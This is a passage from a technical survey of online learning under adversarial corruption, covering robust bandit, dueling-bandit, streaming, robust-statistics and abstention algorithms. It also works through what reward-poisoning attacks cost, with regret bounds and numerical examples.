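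The learner estimates a loss by dividing the observed loss by u, an upper estimate of the probability of visiting the state. Corrupted transitions can make the true probability quite different from u. If the transitions in episode t change by c_t, the estimate may be wrong by about c_t/u. A bonus of that size would cancel the error, as in ExpRb, but the learner doesn't know c_t.

The solution is to change when the algorithm adds bonuses. It sorts the values of u into ranges, each twice as high as the next. It adds a bonus of 4H/u, twice the largest possible error, the first C_P/(2H) times that a state's u falls into a given range, and no bonus for that range afterward. The bonuses add up to at least the total error no matter when the corruption occurs, and they raise the regret by only about C_P per range and state.

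The full bound is less favourable than √T + C_P suggests. It is of order

HS√(AT) + C_P·H·S⁴·A,

plus a term that does not grow with T except through logarithms. With ten states, two actions and five steps, one unit of transition corruption adds 100,000 to the bound, while the largest possible loss in a million episodes is five million. A further reduction removes the need to know C_P.

### Comparisons with flipped outcomes

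People often find it easier to choose between two options than to score one. In a dueling bandit problem, the learner picks two actions and sees only which one wins, and an adversary can flip the reported winner. One reason to study these problems is to train language models on human preferences.

For pairwise comparisons among K separate arms, Agarwal and co-authors gave the first robust algorithm in 2021. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022), by Saha and Gaillard, improved the regret bound using the self-bounding argument from Tsallis-INF. The paper assumes that one arm beats every other arm more than half the time. With ten arms, gaps of 0.1 and a corruption budget of 100, the older bound is about 190,000 and the newer one about 190, ignoring constants and logarithms.

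*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) studies comparisons between actions described by feature vectors. A strong adversary sees the chosen pair and the true winner before deciding whether to flip the label. Each flip counts as corruption of size 1, so C is the number of flips. The probability that one action beats another is σ(xᵀθ), where x is the difference between their feature vectors and σ is an increasing function, such as the logistic function.

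The weights of CW-OFUL depend on the uncertainty of a single action. A comparison reveals only the difference between two actions, so the algorithm for this setting, RCDB, bases the weight min(1, α/u) on the uncertainty u of their feature difference. Suppose that a news site has compared sports stories with each other thousands of times, and political stories with each other, but never sport with politics. Every story is familiar, yet one flipped label in a comparison between the two groups could move the estimate a long way. A flip between two new but nearly identical stories does almost no harm. RCDB fits θ by weighted maximum likelihood and chooses the pair with the highest sum of estimated rewards plus a bonus for the uncertainty of their difference.

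With a known budget, the regret is of order

κ(d√T + dC).

Here κ is again 1 divided by the smallest slope of the curve, whereas Di and colleagues use κ for the slope itself. Up to logarithmic factors, no algorithm can do better for general curves. For the logistic curve, κ grows exponentially with B, the largest allowed length of θ, from about 9.5 at B = 1 to about 405 at B = 3.

A second algorithm, RCDB-S, estimates the slope separately for each pair. Good actions have similar rewards, and the logistic curve is steep where rewards are similar, so κ disappears from the √T term. κ remains in the corruption term because the adversary can wait for a pair on the flat part of the curve. The new bound also has a term of order d²B²κ² that does not depend on T. With ten features, a million rounds and 100 flips, RCDB-S lowers the bound for B = 1 from about 105,000 to about 30,000. For B = 3, the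 d²B²κ² term alone is about 150 million, so without corruption the new bound is lower than the old one only beyond a billion rounds. The group reports that RCDB outperformed earlier dueling algorithms on synthetic data under several kinds of false feedback.

If the actions are points in a continuous space, the learner can compare its current point with a nearby one and move towards the winner. *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (2024) analyses this method when the distance between the points is proportional to T^−α, with α up to 1/4, and the corruption is at most of order T^ρ. A smaller α makes this distance longer and a real difference easier to see, but even without corruption the regret can be at least of order T^{1−α}. For a million rounds, T^{1−α} is about 32,000 with α = 1/4 and 251,000 with α = 0.1.

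### Constraints under corruption

A learner may also have to respect limits, for example on the side effects of a treatment. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues, 2026) gives every arm a loss and a constraint value, which is positive when the arm breaks the limit. The learner has to keep both its regret and its total violation small, and rounds well within the limit do not offset violations in other rounds.

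If the constraints change arbitrarily, no algorithm can keep both quantities sublinear. Earlier algorithms respond by competing with only a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of the best possible reward, where ρ is the margin by which some mixture of arms satisfies the constraints in every round. For ρ = 0.1 that is 9 per cent, however mild the changes are. Stradi and colleagues let the losses vary freely and put a budget C∞ on the constraints alone. (They add up the changes to all arms in a round instead of taking the largest.)

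The learner plays only mixtures that appear permitted from its data. Corrupted data can make the best mixture look forbidden, and the learner then cannot compete with it. If the learner sees the values of all arms after each round, it can use a form of mirror descent that adapts quickly when the permitted set changes. Its regret and constraint violation are then both of order √T + C∞, even if it doesn't know the corruption budget.

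If the learner sees only the arm it plays, it has to explore uniformly for about T^β rounds first, with β chosen in advance. For β of at least ½, the violation is then of order T^β + C∞ and the regret of order

T^β + C∞·T^{1−β}.

With a million rounds and a budget of 100, β = ½ gives a regret of about 101,000 and a violation of about 1,100. Longer exploration with β = ⅔ reduces the regret to about 20,000 but raises the violation to about 10,100.

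### Fairness under corruption

A video platform that favours one creator over another affects both creators' incomes. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits*, require that an arm have a higher probability of being chosen than another only if its true expected reward for that viewer is higher. This must hold with high probability for every possible viewer in every round.

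Without corruption, the fairness requirement raises the best possible regret for linear rewards from order log T to order (log T)². Until a fair learner has enough data to determine which of two arms is better, it must choose them with equal probability, whereas an ordinary learner can already favour the one more likely to be better.

An attack can make a learner unfair without changing the order of its regret. Zhang and Wang construct one that causes a number of unfair decisions proportional to T, with a budget that is constant up to logarithmic factors. The attack relies on nearly tied arms. If the arms are creators on a platform, favouring the wrong one loses almost no reward but still takes viewers away from the other, so a platform that monitored only its reward would miss the attack.

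The robust algorithm explores more and requires a larger measured lead before it treats arms unequally, and the expected corruption determines the size of both adjustments. For linear rewards, it stays fair with regret of order (log T)² + C, which is the best possible.

If rewards are assumed only to vary smoothly with the viewer's features, corruption can do more damage, because the learner estimates each region of the feature space from nearby data alone. With three features, twice-differentiable rewards and few viewers for whom the arms nearly tie (a margin exponent of 1), the corruption term is of order C^{4/5}T^{1/5}. Over T = 1,000,000 rounds, a corruption budget of C = 100 adds about 630 to the regret, up to constant factors, instead of 100.

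Zhang and Wang tested the algorithms on synthetic data and on a simulated wine brokerage built from real wine-quality records. Without corruption, the fair algorithms made far fewer unfair decisions than standard ones and had competitive regret. Under attack, the robust versions substantially reduced both the unfairness and the lost reward.

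## What a regret bound says about the cost of poisoning a learner

The theorems so far start from a corruption budget and bound the regret that follows. The operator of an advertising platform may want to know the reverse, namely how much corruption it takes to make the learner useless. The same theorems give an answer. Suppose an algorithm's regret is at most

f(T) + g(C)

against every adversary with budget C. An attacker who causes a regret of cT, for some fraction c, must then have a budget that satisfies

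g(C) ≥ cT − f(T).

Any attack, known or unknown, needs at least the smallest such C in corruption. Lower bounds on regret give an upper limit on how much corruption an attacker needs, because each one comes with an adversary that forces that much regret.

### Thresholds for ten arms and a million rounds

With K = 10 and T = 1,000,000, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the best possible regret on clean data is √(KT), or about 3,160. Widening the confidence intervals to account for a known corruption budget C gives a regret bound of √(KT) + KC against a strong adversary. To force the maximum regret of a million, the attacker therefore needs 10C ≥ 996,800, or about 99,700 units of corruption. Phased elimination, which does not use the budget, has a bound of √(KT) + KC², so the attacker needs about 316 units.

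| Learner | Adversary | Regret bound | Minimum budget for regret 100,000 | Minimum budget for regret 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widened intervals, budget known | strong | √(KT) + KC | 9,700 | 99,700 |
| Phased elimination, budget unknown | strong | √(KT) + KC² | 98 | 316 |
| Copies with Exp3.P, budget unknown | strong | √(KC)·T^(2/3) | 10 | 1,000 |
| Tsallis-INF, budget unknown | weak | √(KT) + C∞ | 96,800 | 997,000 |
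| UCB without protection | strong | none | none | none |

For UCB, the published attacks below succeed with a budget of order log T, and ln T is about 14 here.

If each unit of corruption were a false click that cost the attacker one cent, ruining phased elimination would cost at least $3. Ruining the learner with a known budget would cost about $1,000, and a weak adversary would need about $10,000 to ruin Tsallis-INF. When the budget is unknown, the price per round also falls as the horizon grows. Over a billion rounds, phased elimination's threshold is 10,000 units, or 0.001 per cent of the rounds instead of 0.03 per cent.

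The figure of 99,700 applies only to a learner whose allowance is that large. An operator who sets the allowance at 9,700 is guaranteed at most 100,000 regret, but may incur much of it even without an attack.

### What published attacks cost

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) studies a strong adversary who wants the learner to play one particular inferior arm in nearly every round. The attack works against UCB and against ε-greedy, which plays the best-looking arm but tries a random one with a small probability that shrinks over time. For a fixed number of arms, the attacker needs total corruption of order log T against either algorithm, and doesn't need to know the arms' mean rewards.

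Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, showed that the attacker doesn't need to know the algorithm either. Their attack uses total corruption of order log T against any learner whose regret without corruption is of order log T with high probability. In simulations with two arms and 100,000 rounds, it used much more corruption against UCB than the attack designed for UCB, and slightly more against ε-greedy than the attack designed for ε-greedy.

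They also considered a site that collects rewards all day and updates its algorithm at night, so an attacker can edit the whole log at once. In 1,000 trials with five arms and 1,000 rounds, every attack on ε-greedy, UCB and Thompson sampling steered the next choice as intended. The attacks changed the rewards by less than 10, 2 and 5 per cent respectively. Each percentage is a ratio of square roots of sums of squares, so it does not convert directly into C.

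In *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses*, Zuo (2020) reduced the total corruption used to attack UCB to order √(log T), up to smaller factors, and proved that no attack on UCB can succeed with a lower order. The table gives the average total corruption used by attacks in simulations with two arms, a gap of 1 and a million rounds.

| Standard deviation of the rewards | Jun and colleagues' attack on UCB | Zuo's attack on UCB | Zuo's attack on Thompson sampling |
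|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 129 | 2.4 | 13.9 |
| 1 | 242 | 15.9 | 19.7 |
| 2 | 368 | 30.7 | 25.0 |

In every run of Zuo's attacks, the learner played the better arm at most twice, so about 16 units of corruption caused a regret of nearly a million. At this horizon, with a standard deviation of 1, the lower bound rules out only attacks that use less than about 0.8 units of corruption.

These costs assume that the attacker can change a single reward by any amount. Spending 16 units over two pulls means changing each reward by about eight, which is impossible on a platform that records clicks as 0 or 1. If rewards must stay between 0 and 1, UCB keeps trying the better arm of the two-arm example (means 0.9 and 0.5) until it has seen about 124 zeros, so the attack takes about 112 units of corruption. That amount grows like log T. Di and Gu point out that a learner can enforce this limit by clipping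 observed rewards to their known range, which changes regret bounds only by constants.

ε-greedy is more expensive to attack than UCB when changes are unlimited. It retries each arm at a scheduled rate whatever the past rewards were, so the attacker has to pay at every retry, and Zuo proves that the cost is at least of order log T.

### Why low regret makes a learner cheap to attack

He and colleagues prove that a strong adversary can make a learner's regret linear in T with a budget on the order of R, the learner's clean regret. The attacks on UCB are cases of this theorem. Jun and colleagues use the main idea of the proof as a benchmark for their own attacks.

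Suppose arms 1 and 2 pay 0 or 1, with means 0.9 and 0.5. In a decoy problem, arm 1 has mean 0.1 and arm 2 still has mean 0.5. Whenever the learner plays arm 1, the adversary turns a reward of 1 into 0 with probability 8/9. The reported rewards from arm 1 then have mean 0.1, so the learner's data have exactly the same distribution as in the decoy problem.

In the decoy problem, each pull of the arm with mean 0.1 costs the learner 0.4, and its total regret is at most R. It therefore plays that arm at most R/0.4 = 2.5R times on average. It does the same under attack, because it cannot tell the two situations apart. Each of these pulls costs the adversary 0.8 on average, so the attack costs at most

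0.8 × 2.5R = 2R.

In all the other rounds the learner plays the truly worse arm and loses 0.4, so its expected regret is at least 0.4(T − 2.5R) = 0.4T − R.

Fixing the adversary's budget changes only the constants. By Markov's inequality, the learner plays the hidden arm more than 10R times with probability at most one quarter. Each change is at most 1, so a budget of 10R lasts through the final round with probability at least three quarters, in which case the learner loses at least 0.4T − 4R.

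The table applies the argument to algorithms for which earlier sections gave the loss on clean data in the two-arm example. The figure for Tsallis-INF is an upper bound from its theorem. The other figures assume that every sample average equals its true mean.

| Algorithm | Loss in a million clean rounds | Cost of the attack | Regret under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active arm elimination | 198 | 400 | 399,800 |
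| Tsallis-INF | at most 235 | at most 470 | at least 399,800 |
| Widened intervals, allowance 300 | 1,060 | 2,100 | 398,900 |
| Multi-layer race | 3,300 | 6,600 | 396,700 |
| BARBAT | 32,000 | 64,000 | 368,000 |
| BARBAR | 77,000 | 154,000 | 323,000 |

BARBAR's heavy exploration looked wasteful on clean data, but it means this particular attack needs almost 400 times as much corruption against BARBAR as against arm elimination. Other attacks on BARBAR may need less. Tsallis-INF has one of the best guarantees against weak adversaries, but a strong adversary can ruin it with less than 500 units of corruption. A weak adversary would need about 800,000 units for the same decoy.

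With K arms, the attack needs even less corruption. Suppose one arm in the decoy problem has mean 0.5 and the other K − 1 have mean 0.1. The worse arms get at most 2.5R pulls in total, so at least one of them gets no more than 2.5R/(K − 1). If that arm has true mean 0.9, hiding it takes at most 2R/(K − 1) corruption. For a learner with regret of order √(KT) on clean data, this is of order √(T/K), or 316 in the example. Phased elimination has the same threshold, so no other algorithm with that clean regret and no knowledge of the budget can beat it by more than constants and logarithms.

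### The trade-off between α and β

Suppose that an algorithm that does not know the budget has a regret bound of order

T^α + C^β

for every C, with α below 1. Its regret on clean data is then at most of order T^α, so a budget of that order is enough to make the regret linear. The bound has to remain true at that budget, where its second term is of order T^(αβ). This must be at least of order T, and therefore

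β ≥ 1/α.

With α = ½, β must be at least 2, which is the exponent in phased elimination's bound. With α = ⅔, β must be at least 1.5.

The corruption term reaches T when C = T^(1/β), which is at most T^α. Ignoring constants and the number of arms, the largest corruption budget for which such a bound gives a guarantee is therefore at most the regret it allows on clean data. For a million rounds, this limit is 1,000 units for α = ½ and 10,000 for α = ⅔. An operator who wants to force attackers to use a larger budget has to accept more regret when nobody attacks, as with the Exp3.P copies, whose clean regret is about 31,600 instead of 3,160.

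This limit still applies when the budget is known. A learner with an allowance of C₀ has a clean regret of at most order √(KT) + KC₀. Dividing by K gives the corruption the decoy attack needs, √(T/K) + C₀, which is 10,316 when C₀ is 10,000. Knowing the budget lets the operator choose a suitable point on the trade-off, but attacks somewhat above the allowance can still succeed.

At the far end of the trade-off, α is 1 and the learner explores at a constant rate forever. Zuo's *smoothed response* plays each arm that does not look best with probability ε/K. It earns at least a fraction 1 − ε of the best possible reward, minus a sublinear term, if the corruption grows more slowly than T. With ten arms and ε = 0.05, the learner plays arms that look worse in 4.5 per cent of rounds, even if their means are obvious.

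Zuo tested it on two arms with means 0.5 and 0.2 over 100,000 rounds, with 1,000 units of corruption that turned the better arm's successes into failures. With more exploration, the learner found the better arm sooner but collected less reward in the long run. Recovery can be slow, because the better arm's average stays below 0.2 until the learner has played it about 3,300 times, which takes about 67,000 rounds if the learner tries it in 5 per cent of them.

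Zuo proposes replacing regret with the fraction of the best reward that the learner earns, arguing that for any algorithm some sublinear budget causes linear regret. This is true if the adversary's budget can be any sublinear function of T. If an operator has reason to believe that the budget is below a threshold like those in the first table, regret bounds still give a stronger guarantee.

### Linear bandits that resist cheap attacks

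With separate arms, the rewards from one arm carry no information about the others, so an attacker can make the best arm look bad by corrupting only its rewards. In a linear bandit, the arms share the weights θ, so uncorrupted rewards from one arm can be inconsistent with false rewards from another. *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* shows that some linear problems are unattackable, meaning that no sublinear budget can make the learner play the target arm in a constant fraction of the rounds. Whether a problem is attackable depends on whether a convex quadratic program has a solution.

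In a successful attack, the learner plays the target arm most of the time, so falsifying that arm's rewards would take too much corruption. The learner therefore estimates the target's reward correctly. To make the target look best, the attacker needs false weights θ′ that give the target its true reward and every other arm a lower one. If no permissible θ′ does this, the attack fails.

Suppose a news site describes articles by their amounts of sport and politics, with true weights of 0.6 and 0.2. A sport article (1, 0) has a click rate of 0.6, a politics article (0, 1) has 0.2, and a mixed article (0.5, 0.5) has 0.4. The attacker can promote the politics article with false weights of 0.1 and 0.2, which lower the sport article to 0.1 and the mixed article to 0.15. It cannot promote the mixed article, because under any weights that article's click rate is the average of the other two, so one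 of them is at least as good.

The protection is complete if no inferior arm passes the test. Suppose the site has only the sport article and a short version of it, (0.5, 0), with a click rate of 0.3. Honest clicks on the short version imply that the full article earns 0.6. Rewards from both versions are used to estimate the same weight, so C units of corruption shift the estimate by at most 4C/n after n rounds. To make the short version look better, the attacker has to push the estimate below zero, which takes at least 0.15n units. Against UCB with separate arms, the corruption needed grows only logarithmically with n.

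These conditions also limit what an unmodified algorithm can withstand. If each arm has its own feature, LinUCB is essentially UCB, and an attacker can defeat it with a corruption budget of a power of log T when the gaps are constant. The paper's result that LinUCB withstands corruption below order √T therefore can't apply to such arms.

Even where an attack is possible, shared features can increase the amount of corruption it requires. With 1,000 articles and ten features, treating the articles as separate arms gives a threshold of about 970 units over a million rounds for a known budget. If click rates are linear in the features, the bound d√T + dC gives a threshold of 99,000. The lower bounds that Di and Gu list show that, in the worst case, a strong adversary needs only on the order of T/d units.

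### What the threshold does not certify

Including the constants in a regret bound can remove most of the threshold, the amount of corruption that the bound guarantees an attacker needs. For arm elimination with widened intervals, nine worse arms, a gap of 0.4, a million rounds and a failure probability of 0.01, the explicit regret bound is about 30,800 + 72C. Playing a worse arm in every round gives a regret of 400,000, so the bound guarantees that an attacker needs about 5,100 units of corruption to force this. The version without constants gives a threshold of nearly 40,000. For 100,000 rounds, the threshold is 170 with constants and 3,900 without them. Below about 67,000 rounds, the explicit bound guarantees no threshold.

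If a bound holds only on average, as Tsallis-INF's does, an attacker who accepts a small chance of success may need less corruption than the threshold. An expected regret of at most 10,000 allows a regret of a million in one run out of a hundred.

The budget usually counts only changes to rewards. Di and Gu, for example, assume that the learner knows the features of every action. If an attacker replaces an article's features x with x′ in the log, the recorded reward differs from the linear prediction by (x − x′)ᵀθ, which acts like a reward corruption of that size. An error of 0.01 in every round adds up to 10,000 over a million rounds, so the operator must include it in the budget. If the learner also chooses its actions from false features, it may pick the wrong article for a visitor even when it knows θ exactly, and the regret bound does not cover that loss.

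An attacker may care about which arm the learner plays, not how much reward it loses. Suppose a rival's advertisement is only 0.01 worse than the best one. Playing it in all million rounds causes a regret of 10,000, so the minimum corruption that the bound √(KT) + KC proves the attacker needs falls from 99,700 units to about 680. If the difference is 0.003, the total regret is 3,000, which the bound allows even without corruption, so the proven minimum is zero.

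An attacker can have the even narrower goal of forcing a contextual bandit to choose a particular arm for a particular context. Ma, Jun and colleagues (2018) showed in *Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits* that slight changes to logged rewards can do this. If only one visitor has that context, the learner loses at most 1, so no regret bound can rule out the attack.

The budget covers corruption from every source. If faulty tracking already falsifies 200 clicks in a million rounds, an attacker targeting phased elimination needs to falsify only about 116 more to reach the threshold of 316. An operator's corruption allowance therefore has to cover these tracking errors as well as whatever the attacker can add.

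## Data streams with corrupted or adaptively chosen items

In research on data streams, "robust" often means something different from withstanding a limited amount of false feedback. An adversary may send only genuine items but choose them to exploit the algorithm's past answers. It may instead falsify a fixed fraction of the data, inject correctly labelled examples that mislead a learner, or tamper with a sample that the algorithm receives in advance. Some of these problems have no corruption budget, and in others the damage grows with the budget differently than bandit regret does.

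### Streams that react to the algorithm's answers

A streaming algorithm reads a long sequence of items once, using far less memory than it would take to store them. For example, a network router might count how many different addresses it has seen. With n possible items, a deterministic algorithm needs memory of order n even to approximate this count. Practical algorithms therefore keep a sketch, which is a short summary computed with random numbers drawn at the start. Their usual analysis assumes that the stream does not depend on those numbers.

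Ben-Eliezer, Jayaram and colleagues dropped that assumption in *A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms* (2020). In each round of their game, an adversary sends an item, the algorithm publishes its current estimate, and the adversary uses that estimate to choose the next item. The algorithm fails if any estimate is outside a factor of 1 ± ε of the true value. Every item counts as genuine, so there is no corruption to limit.

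An adversary can easily defeat the AMS sketch, named after Alon, Matias and Szegedy, in this game. The sketch estimates F₂, the sum of the squared counts of all items, which measures how much a stream repeats itself. The simplest version gives every possible item a random sign, +1 or −1, and keeps one counter. Each arriving item adds its sign to the counter, and the square of the counter equals F₂ on average. Suppose the adversary sends two different items and sees the estimate fall to 0. Their signs must be opposite, so if the adversary sends each item 1,000 times in total, F₂ is two million but the estimate is still 0. Real sketches average the estimates from many counters, which makes the signs harder to infer, but Ben-Eliezer and colleagues show that an adversary can still defeat the AMS sketch.

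A sketch is linear if it multiplies the vector of counts by a fixed random matrix. Hardt and Woodruff proved in 2013 that no linear sketch much smaller than the data can withstand an adversary who can both insert and delete items. Such an adversary can learn which changes to the counts the matrix maps to zero, and then make large changes that leave the sketch unchanged.

Braverman, Hassidim and colleagues (2021) show in *Adversarial Robustness of Streaming Algorithms through Importance Sampling* that many algorithms that sample items by importance are robust to adaptively chosen items without modification. The adversary can influence the probability that an item is kept, but the algorithm uses fresh randomness for each item, which the adversary cannot learn from earlier answers. The result covers standard methods for regression and clustering.

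### Switching between sketches

Ben-Eliezer and colleagues make ordinary sketches work on adaptively chosen items by running several independent copies on the same stream. The algorithm publishes the first copy's estimate, rounded to a power of 1 + ε, and repeats that answer until the copy's rounded estimate changes. It then publishes the new value, discards that copy and moves on to the next one. The adversary learns nothing new from a repeated answer, and the algorithm discards a copy as soon as its answer changes, so the stream each copy faces while in use does not depend on its random numbers.

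The number of copies depends on the flip number, the largest number of times that the true value can change by a factor of 1 + ε. If items can't be deleted, a count of distinct items never falls. Over a million items with ε = 0.1, it can grow by a factor of 1.1 at most about 145 times, because 1.1¹⁴⁵ is about a million. Reusing old copies reduces the number of copies needed. With a million possible items, and ignoring constants and smaller logarithms, a standard sketch needs about 120 bits, the robust version about 1,200, and a deterministic algorithm a million.

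A second method uses one copy of the algorithm with an extremely small probability of failure. The flip number limits how often the rounded answers can change, and therefore how many sequences of answers and how many streams a given adversary can produce. The algorithm is very probably correct on all of these streams. For counting distinct items, an algorithm based on cryptography needs almost no extra memory, provided the adversary has limited computing power.

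Hassidim, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms via Differential Privacy*, reduced the number of copies from the order of the flip number to its square root, up to logarithmic factors. Differential privacy limits how much a published result can depend on any single record in a database. Here, each copy's random numbers are treated as a record. The algorithm publishes a noisy median of the copies' estimates, and computes a new one only when too many copies disagree with the old answer. Each answer then reveals so little about any one copy that the algorithm can keep using all of them. In the example above, the square root of 145 is about 12, but the logarithmic factors can cancel a saving of that size, so the method helps most when the flip number is large.

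### Streams with deletions

*Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that estimates F₂ on long streams with deletions, using memory that grows only as a power of log n and of 1/ε. Many researchers had believed that such streams required memory of order n, because an adversary can make the flip number as large as the length of the stream by inserting and deleting the same item over and over.

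The attacks on linear sketches work by learning random numbers fixed at the start, so the new algorithm keeps drawing more and starts fresh sketches partway through the stream. Let z be the vector of counts when a fresh sketch starts, and q the changes since then. The quantity to estimate is

‖z + q‖² = ‖z‖² + 2z·q + ‖q‖².

The old sketch estimates ‖z‖² and the fresh one estimates ‖q‖². If z and q are nearly orthogonal, the middle term, 2⟨z, q⟩, is close to zero and the algorithm can add the two estimates. If the middle term is large, q is correlated with z, and the algorithm can use q to build an approximation of z that improves later estimates. The algorithm uses the old sketch to check whether an estimate was wrong. Each error lets it improve the approximation, so errors are rare and the checks reveal little about the old sketch's randomness.

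The memory in that result grows as 1/ε⁴. For an error of one per cent this is 100 million, ignoring logarithms, which is more than it would take to keep a counter for each of a million items. In *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams*, Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (2026) reduced it to 1/ε², or 10,000 for the same error, which is about what a standard sketch needs on a stream fixed in advance. They show that a single sketch of this size can answer about 1/ε² adaptively chosen queries, and a known attack breaks it after roughly that many. Their algorithm arranges its sketches so that none has to answer more.

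The same technique helps scientists who choose each statistical test after seeing the results of earlier ones, and so risk drawing conclusions that hold only for their sample. Again ignoring constants and logarithms, the previous method needed on the order of a million data points to answer 10,000 questions chosen this way to within 0.01, while the new one needs about 20,000.

### Estimating a mean in one pass

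In *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2022) estimate the mean of a d-dimensional distribution when an adversary may change a fraction ε of it. Their algorithm receives ε and draws independent samples from the changed distribution. Because the adversary acts before sampling starts, it cannot time its outliers or react to the algorithm.

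Suppose the honest data follow a standard normal distribution in 1,000 dimensions, so that a typical sample lies about 32 units from the mean. An adversary replaces one per cent of the data with points 32 units from the mean, all in the same direction. A filter based on length, like the one for gradients in online convex optimization, would not remove these points because they are about as long as honest ones. They shift the average by about 0.32, but they also raise the variance in that direction from 1 to about 11, which makes them detectable. The standard remedy finds a direction with too much variance, removes or down-weights the points far out along it, and repeats until no such direction remains.

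Earlier versions of this method kept all the data and used memory of order d². Each filter is a direction and a threshold, which take about d numbers to store, and the method could need about d filters. Diakonikolas and colleagues use a version in which the number of filters grows only as a power of a logarithm. The algorithm makes a single pass and cannot return to old points, so it applies the filters found so far to new samples and keeps those that pass. These samples behave like draws from a cleaner distribution, and the algorithm uses them to find the next filter. The total memory is of order d, up to logarithms.

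For uncorrupted data like those in the example, the error is of order ε√log(1/ε), or about 0.02. If the uncorrupted data are only known to have bounded variance in every direction, the error is of order √ε, or 0.1. As with malicious noise, more data cannot remove this error. Using so little memory also requires a stream on the order of d²/ε² samples, or ten billion in the example.

The method extends to linear and logistic regression, including when both the features and the responses are corrupted. *Nearly-Linear Time and Streaming Algorithms for Outlier-Robust PCA* (2023) presents the first one-pass algorithm that uses less than d² memory for principal component analysis with outliers, which means finding the directions in which the uncorrupted data vary most.

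### Correctly labelled examples chosen to mislead

An adversary who picks the items can also hurt a learner while reporting only true labels. Rules with a single threshold, for example, have infinite Littlestone dimension, so the adversary can force a mistake in every round. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a setting where the learner may decline to predict. In each round, the adversary either lets an item be drawn from a fixed distribution or injects one of its own. The learner predicts a label or abstains, then sees the true label, but is never told which items were injected.

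The learner's total error is the number of wrong predictions on all items plus the number of abstentions on natural items. For example, if 600 of 1,000 items are injected, and the learner abstains on 550 of those and on 20 natural items, and makes three wrong predictions on injected items and two on natural ones, its total error is 5 + 20 = 25. The 550 abstentions on injected items do not count because, in the paper's medical example, a doctor should not have to guess about a case outside her knowledge, though she should still diagnose ordinary patients.

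To learn a threshold without making mistakes, the learner can predict only when every rule that fits the past labels agrees, and abstain otherwise. It abstains on a natural item only if the item falls between the nearest known items on either side of the threshold, and after n natural items the chance of that is about 2/n. Over a million rounds this adds up to at most about 28 abstentions on natural items, however many items the adversary injects, because injected items can only narrow the gap. The same policy fails for rules that mark one interval as positive. As long as the learner has seen only negative items, almost any new item could lie in a tiny undiscovered interval, so the learner would abstain forever.

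Goel and colleagues solve the general case when the learner knows the natural distribution. They measure the remaining uncertainty by the probability that the surviving rules can label j random natural items in every possible way. When an item arrives, the learner computes what this probability would become under each possible label. If both values are at least 0.6 times the current probability, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label with the larger value, so a mistake cuts the probability by at least 40 per cent. Natural items rarely cause abstentions, because both values can often be large only if j + 1 random items are also likely to be labelled in every way. The learner prevents this by starting with j equal to the VC dimension d, where it is impossible, and reducing j by one each time the probability for j items becomes negligible.

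The learner makes about d² log T mistakes over T rounds and abstains on at most 6d natural items on average. For d = 10 and a million rounds, that is about 1,400 mistakes and at most 60 such abstentions. Heinzler has since corrected some inaccuracies in the proofs.

Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, combine the probabilities for all j into one weighted sum, in which the weight of the jth probability is β^j. The sum starts at no more than (1 + β)^d, never falls below 1, and loses at least a quarter of its value with each mistake. The number of mistakes is therefore at most

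d ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3),

and the expected number of natural abstentions is at most 2T/β. With β = T, the example allows 480 mistakes and two abstentions.

A learner that does not know the distribution must accept many more errors. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first algorithm with sublinear error for every class of finite VC dimension. Its guarantee requires the adversary to plan all injections before the first round. But for d = 10 and a million rounds, its bound on abstentions exceeds the number of rounds. Against the same kind of adversary, Blanchard and colleagues obtain on the order of T^α mistakes and dT^(1−α) natural abstentions for any α from 0 up to 1, and prove that no algorithm can do better in general. In the same example, α = ½ gives 1,000 mistakes and 10,000 abstentions, ignoring constants. The results also hold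 if the learner sees no label after abstaining. Similar bounds exist for linear classifiers against an adversary who reacts to the learner, but they contain a term p⁵(log T)⁵ for p features, which exceeds the number of rounds even for two features and a million rounds.

None of these bounds grows with the number of injected items, but they all rely on true labels. A single false label can eliminate the correct rule, as in the halving algorithm. Heinzler's 2025 thesis therefore studies thresholds when some labels are flipped at random. The adversary still chooses only items, and the learner must decide how much evidence it needs before ruling anything out. Heinzler proves bounds on both kinds of error and leaves the problem open for general classes.

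### A sample of the future with k false items

Some online algorithms make decisions they cannot undo. A cable company, for instance, has to connect each new customer without knowing who will sign up next, and wants to use little cable. The usual measure of performance is the competitive ratio, the algorithm's cost divided by the lowest possible cost in hindsight. If the company connects each customer to the nearest point of the existing network, it can use on the order of log n times the minimum amount of cable for n customers.

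A random sample of a fraction p of the future customers reduces the ratio to order log(1/p). The sampled customers cut a short tour through all the customers into pieces of about 1/p customers each. The company connects the sampled customers first, and each piece is then a separate problem of size about 1/p.

Hebbar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Online Algorithms with a Sample*, let an adversary inspect the sample and replace k of its items. The best possible ratio for the cable problem becomes of order

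log(k/p).

The adversary can pick a group of about k/p customers, of whom about k are in the sample, and replace those k with dummies. The algorithm then has no information about the group and faces a worst-case problem of that size. To prove that the algorithm does no worse than this, one takes the sample items in random order up to the first false one. There are about pn/k of these items, spread almost evenly over the input, so they are nearly as useful as an uncorrupted sample of rate p/k.

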